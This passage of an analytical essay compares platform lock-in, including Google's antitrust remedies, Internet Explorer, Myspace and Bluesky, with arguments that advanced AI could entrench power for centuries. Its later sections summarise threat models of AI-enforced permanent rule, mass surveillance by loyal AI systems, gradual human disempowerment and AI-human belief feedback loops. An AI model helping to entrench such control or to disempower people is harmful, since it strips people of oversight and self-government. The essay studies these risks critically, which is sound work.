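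- A monitor with access to Google's source code will check compliance for six years.

The European Commission reached the opposite view of much the same conduct. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and maintains that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

If Google sold AdX, the new owner would gain nothing by favouring DFP. Conduct rules leave Google's incentive in place and block particular ways of acting on it, so by Ashby's law they work only if they cover enough of Google's possible responses. In 2019, for example, Google stopped letting AdX see rivals' bids before making its own and introduced the unified pricing rules. Brinkema's order also forbids Google to recreate the tie by other means, which is broader than a list of banned practices. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology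 Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that she saw private lawsuits against Google as a further reason for the company to comply.

Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (2026) argues that the two American rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies, but it is too early to know. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* reported that in October 2026 the government and Google were still disputing the final wording of the judgment. The government wanted the connection to Prebid within six months and Google wanted twelve. They also disagreed over who should nominate the monitor, and over whether websites could get their data while still considering a move or only after deciding on one. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported in mid-November that the judgment was still unfinished and that Google intended to appeal.

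Once the order takes effect, it will be worth watching whether AdX lowers its fee, currently 20 percent of what advertisers pay through it. The government's expert predicted that ending the unified pricing rules would reduce the fee to about 16.6 percent, so a website would receive $83.40 instead of $80 from every $100. If the fee falls and AdX keeps its customers, they probably value its large supply of advertisers. If the fee does not fall, either the rules mattered less than the government claimed or Google has found another way to protect its income. The comparison will need care because Google's revenue from this business has long been declining for other reasons.

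### Platforms that lost their position

Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the browser market in the early 2000s and came with almost every new computer. Google's Chrome, which people had to download, overtook it worldwide in 2012, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Being the default does little to protect a product if a rival is clearly better and people can find that out. Google promoted Chrome to them on the world's most visited web page. Network effects were also weak, since most websites worked in either browser. But the market was soon concentrated again, and by 2025 Chrome had about two thirds of it or more.

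Myspace lost its lead to Facebook despite network effects. News Corporation bought Myspace's parent company for $580 million in 2005, when Myspace was becoming the largest social network in the United States, and sold the site for about $35 million in 2011. Facebook caught up with Myspace in the American market in May 2009. Over the previous year, Facebook's American audience had nearly doubled, while Myspace's had fallen by only about 5 percent. At that stage, Facebook was growing mainly by attracting people who were new to social networks or who used both sites, rather than people who had left Myspace.

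The movement from X to Bluesky, a similar network, is a harder test because almost everyone who wanted such a service already had one. Bluesky grew from about 10 million accounts in September 2024 to 20 million that November, after the US presidential election, and passed 40 million about a year later, but many accounts stopped posting. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 21 percent of American adults used X and 4 percent used Bluesky.

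Dorian Quelle and colleagues followed 300,000 academics on X and found that 18 percent had moved to Bluesky by early 2025. Academics were more likely to move soon after people they followed had moved, and those who rebuilt more of their old network stayed more active. Bluesky made rebuilding easier with "starter packs", lists that let a newcomer follow a whole group at once. So a community can leave if enough of its members go at about the same time, even when the platform keeps its overall lead. X lost some groups, but not enough to give everyone else a reason to follow.

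Chatbots may threaten search engines more than a rival search engine could. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and research by OpenAI and outside economists found that requests for information had grown from 14 to 24 percent of its messages in a year. Search shares usually count only search engines, so Google's could stay at 90 percent even if half of all questions went to chatbots. *Market or Markets?* (2024) notes that Google's apparent share also depends on how researchers divide up the market and count repeated searches. It also notes that Bing added a chatbot before Google but did not visibly gain from it.

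So far people seem to be asking more questions in total. Google's owner, Alphabet, announced on 28 October 2026 that searches were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, as Digiday reports. Search revenue rose 12 percent to $63.35 billion. Google has kept its users partly by making its search engine more like a chatbot, but that version earns less from each search. Alphabet's shares fell by about 12.6 percent the day after the announcement. Google has thus kept up its number of searches, but the value of each search has come under some pressure, which market shares do not measure.

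### Moving between AI assistants

Market shares among AI assistants have changed quickly. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbots fell from about 87 to 65 percent in the year to January 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6 to 21 percent. ChatGPT could have lost share without losing users, because total visits may have grown. If they doubled over that year, for example, visits to ChatGPT would have risen by about half. The figures also omit visits through phone apps.

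Businesses appear to change AI suppliers less often than the rapid release of new models might suggest. Menlo Ventures, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, surveyed business customers in 2025 and found that 11 percent had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. This does not necessarily indicate lock-in, because customers have little reason to leave a supplier that keeps improving, and many programs can use a different company's model after modest changes.

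Individuals may stay with an assistant mainly because of what it has learned about them and because they are attached to it, as some users were to GPT-4o. Defaults will matter too, since Google can build Gemini into Android phones and Chrome. Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive deals covers Gemini for this reason. Researchers could repeat the Bing experiment with assistants by paying people to use a different one for two weeks and then asking them to choose. If they transferred the old assistant's stored memories to the new one for a random half of the participants, they could also measure how much of people's loyalty depends on those memories rather than the assistant itself.

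## Could such lock-in last for centuries?

Web browsers, search engines and social networks are all less than forty years old, so their record can't settle whether one could stay dominant for a century. Suppose a dominant platform has a 3 percent chance each year of losing its position. It then has a 54 percent chance of lasting 20 years, but only a 5 percent chance of lasting 100. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.07 percent. A platform that safe would almost certainly last 20 years, but about half of those with a 3 percent yearly risk would too. Twenty years of dominance is therefore weak evidence that a platform will last much longer.

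People who think lock-in could last for centuries therefore rely on arguments about what advanced AI would change.

### Copying a constitution for a million years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed argument that lock-in could last this long in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people with AGI could build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They mostly claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They also use "lock-in" more broadly than writers on platforms do, to cover any feature of the future once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply, which includes human extinction.

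Their argument starts with the ability to copy digital minds. A written constitution leaves out most of what its drafters thought, so later judges have to guess how it applies to new cases. An institution could instead store a digital mind that understood the constitution and consult it in its original form at any later date. It could correct small storage errors by keeping several copies and going with the majority. For example, if each copy of a digit independently has a 1 percent chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of seven about once in 3 million. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

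Preserving a goal does not guarantee that AI systems will keep pursuing it. They have to learn about a changing world, and if their goals are mixed up with their knowledge, as people's seem to be, learning could change both. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original system to judge difficult cases, giving several copies the evidence in different orders, and comparing their verdicts. An institution very worried about drift could ban any line of thought that made the copies disagree, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether.

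All this requires that people can give an AI system the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of that problem, because it could use slow, expensive methods and forbid competitors from using faster ones. They are less certain of this part of the argument than of the rest, and admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. Comparing copies also can't reveal a mistake that every copy inherited, a limit they don't stress.

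The last part of the argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Loyal AI systems would do all the essential work, so a strike or mutiny could not bring the institution down. These systems could also watch everyone else. In 2022, hardware that Finnveden and colleagues thought probably matched or exceeded a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using that much hardware to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. They note that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, which would bring the annual cost down to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion after ten years. They also expect much less surveillance would be enough.

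Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is a poor guide to the future, because AGI could remove its main causes: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years. Dictators mostly lose power in other ways, so longer lives would add little unless something also prevented coups and invasions. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI security forces that never change sides.

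### Power that buys more time

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which responds to the objection that, unless humanity goes extinct, the effects of present actions will eventually "wash out". He uses "persistent path dependence" to describe effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and predictably change how good the future is.

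Some of MacAskill's mechanisms would give people more control over the future. Rulers might live indefinitely, choose the values of their successors, or alter their own minds so that their views could never change. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need to spy on them. Other mechanisms would remove disruptions. For example, if defending a star system were much easier than attacking it, whoever settled it first could keep it, even if nobody had intended the arrangement to be permanent. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest.

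He also argues that nobody would need the means to rule permanently at the start. A world government that could hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how fast the risks fall. Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of these periods. It then has a 48 percent chance of lasting 1,270 years, but only a 17 percent chance of lasting 1.3 million, and the chance keeps shrinking. If the risk of failure instead halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. Even the first case requires the yearly risk to halve whenever the period doubles. Past rulers also had strong incentives to use their power to gain more, and they usually failed in the end. MacAskill's argument depends on new technology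 arriving while the first group is still in power.

He suggests that the founders of the United States may already have locked in their values, if those values have survived for 250 years in a recognisable form and go on to shape institutions that AGI enforces. But the Constitution lasted partly because Americans could amend it, including to abolish slavery. It is a better example of early choices influencing later ones than of anyone preserving a fixed set of values.

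MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking over. This is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen.

### Losing influence without a takeover

A world government that clings to power has leaders whom people could oppose, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone planning it. People steer economies and governments deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible and more important influence because these systems have always needed them to function.

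In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. If AI became cheaper and better than people at most work, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Wages would then stop being the main way money reaches consumers, and producers would have less reason to make what people want.

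Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police would depend on far fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need of their citizens' consent. Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with them, but this limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems could spread among themselves.

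The economic part of the argument is the easiest to challenge, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls it unconvincing as stated. People without jobs could live on income from shares in AI companies or on taxes those companies pay. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. Automation then raises output to 1,000 but cuts total wages to 20. A 10 percent tax on the other 980 would raise 98, more than the 60 that workers earned before.

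Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. In this example, people would be richer but would depend on a government that no longer needed them and might not keep paying them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally promote dictatorship. This is some evidence that established institutions can survive without needing their citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and ministries, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state needs people for almost nothing.

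Another objection is that trustworthy AI advisers would warn people in time, as Christiano and Shulman argued about Critch's production web. A warning would help most if people could each act on it on their own, and less if the remedy were a major reform of government that those in power did not want.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only self-reinforcing feedback and leave out the people who would resist. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

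Jedlička is right that a model that leaves out opposition will exaggerate how smoothly people lose influence, but his examples are less reassuring about the outcome. The Luddites did not stop the machines, and the writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, opposition will be most effective early, before AI can replace the protesters. Jedlička himself expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful group defending it.

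### Beliefs that return as evidence

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) empirically test one version of long-term lock-in. They propose that chatbots learn beliefs from their users, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn them again from users who have become more confident. They define the resulting lock-in as a whole population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs.

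In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly measures the number with some random error, combines the measurement with the AI's estimate, and reports the result to the AI. The AI combines all the reports and sends back a new estimate. Everyone treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier reports.

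The outcome depends on the number of people (n), the weight the AI gives each person's report (a), and the weight each person gives the AI's estimate (b). The group becomes certain of a false value if n × a × b is greater than 1, and eventually finds the true value if the product is less than 1.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.12, so the product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44. If each person starts with one unit of evidence, the AI counts 100 × 0.12 = 12 units. Each person then counts 0.12 × 12 = 1.44 units as new support, which grows to 2.07 after another round trip and 2.99 after a third. New measurements add only one unit at a time, so the errors in the early ones never average out. With weights of 0.08, the same evidence returns as 0.64 units, then 0.41, and keeps shrinking. As in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem about retraining, the result depends on whether the feedback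 is weaker than a threshold, but here strong feedback makes the group settle on the wrong answer instead of preventing it from settling.

The theorem counts any belief that isn't exactly right as "false", which makes it less alarming than it sounds. If single measurements are typically off by 10, this group of 100 would usually settle within 1 of the true value, because the early errors largely cancel out. The threshold depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it took an ordinary average instead, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, the group would pass the threshold only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of knowledge outside the loop could also pull a population away from false beliefs.

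They then simulated the loop with 100 agents run by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had summarised all their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' views converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic.

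Pooling opinions explains why the agents came to agree, but not why their opinions became extreme. On one topic the average opinion started close to 0.5 and ended around 0.9, so something in the language model must have pushed it there. The agents also had instructions on how much to trust the authority, and received no new evidence that might have changed their opinions.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed repetitive messages that probably came from software, which left about 740,000 conversations. They then extracted the ideas in users' messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Their diversity score is high when two randomly chosen ideas tend to be on distant branches. They focused on ideas about morality,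 politics and religion.

If the loop was narrowing people's ideas, diversity should have fallen over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model, presumably trained on more recent human data. Their main measure showed a downward turn at all three switches they could study, although other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches. Among the most active 1 percent of users, diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

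This supports the hypothesis only in part. A new version differs from the old one in style and ability as well as in training data, so people may have started using it for different things. The messages record what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. The study also can't show that any beliefs were false or hard to change, and a fall in diversity that later reversed would not be lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A chatbot company could test the explanation by giving a random half of its users a version trained without recent conversations.

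### What would have to stop

Competition, new technology and law have all weakened dominant platforms, such as Internet Explorer and Myspace. Arguments about the long run differ widely in how they account for these forces.

| Force | Permanent rule by a dominant power | Gradual loss of influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | Ends, or freezes because defence is easier than attack | Continues, and rewards those who rely least on people |
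| New technology | Runs out, or the rulers halt it | Makes people less necessary |
| Law | The rulers write and enforce it | Governments have less reason to protect citizens |

No platform comes close to meeting the conditions in the middle column. Google has no army, can't outlaw its rivals, and still pays to be the default search engine. To rule permanently, a company would have to become a government or work for one, and that government would have to dominate the world. Evidence that people rarely change search engines has almost no bearing on whether this could happen.

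Platforms are more relevant to the argument that humans could lose control gradually, but the fall of a company is not strong evidence against it. When Chrome overtook Internet Explorer, control of the leading browser passed from Microsoft to Google, but users gained no more control over the web. An economy could likewise keep moving away from human control even as its leading firms were replaced.

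Sceptics can reasonably object that permanent rule requires many things to go right for the rulers. If reliable control of AI, world dominance and a lasting wish to keep that dominance each had an independent one in three chance, the chance of all three would be about 4 percent. The best reply is that these conditions are not independent, because a country with reliable AI well before its rivals would be more likely to gain dominance, and its leaders would have more to lose by giving it up.

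Advanced AI could also make ordinary lock-in easier to break. AI assistants could make switching much easier by transferring people's data to a rival platform, and could arrange for people to leave only once enough others had agreed to. They could also help regulators read a company's code. But a company could use the same abilities to identify people who were about to leave and offer each of them a reason to stay. The effect would depend heavily on whether the assistant worked for the user or the platform. Users might also become locked in to the assistant and find it harder to leave than the platform.

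Some stability would be welcome. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those that people endorse, such as those made by democratic vote. It could use the same copying and checking to protect elections or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. But its founders would have to decide in advance which changes to allow, and later generations might be unable to correct a mistaken choice.

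Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy AI accounts for and how many major corporate decisions it makes. Those figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take that work back. A government department or company could test this more directly by returning the same automated task to its staff for a week each year and recording the cost. If the cost rose every year, that would mean the system was becoming more entrenched, even if it had worked perfectly.
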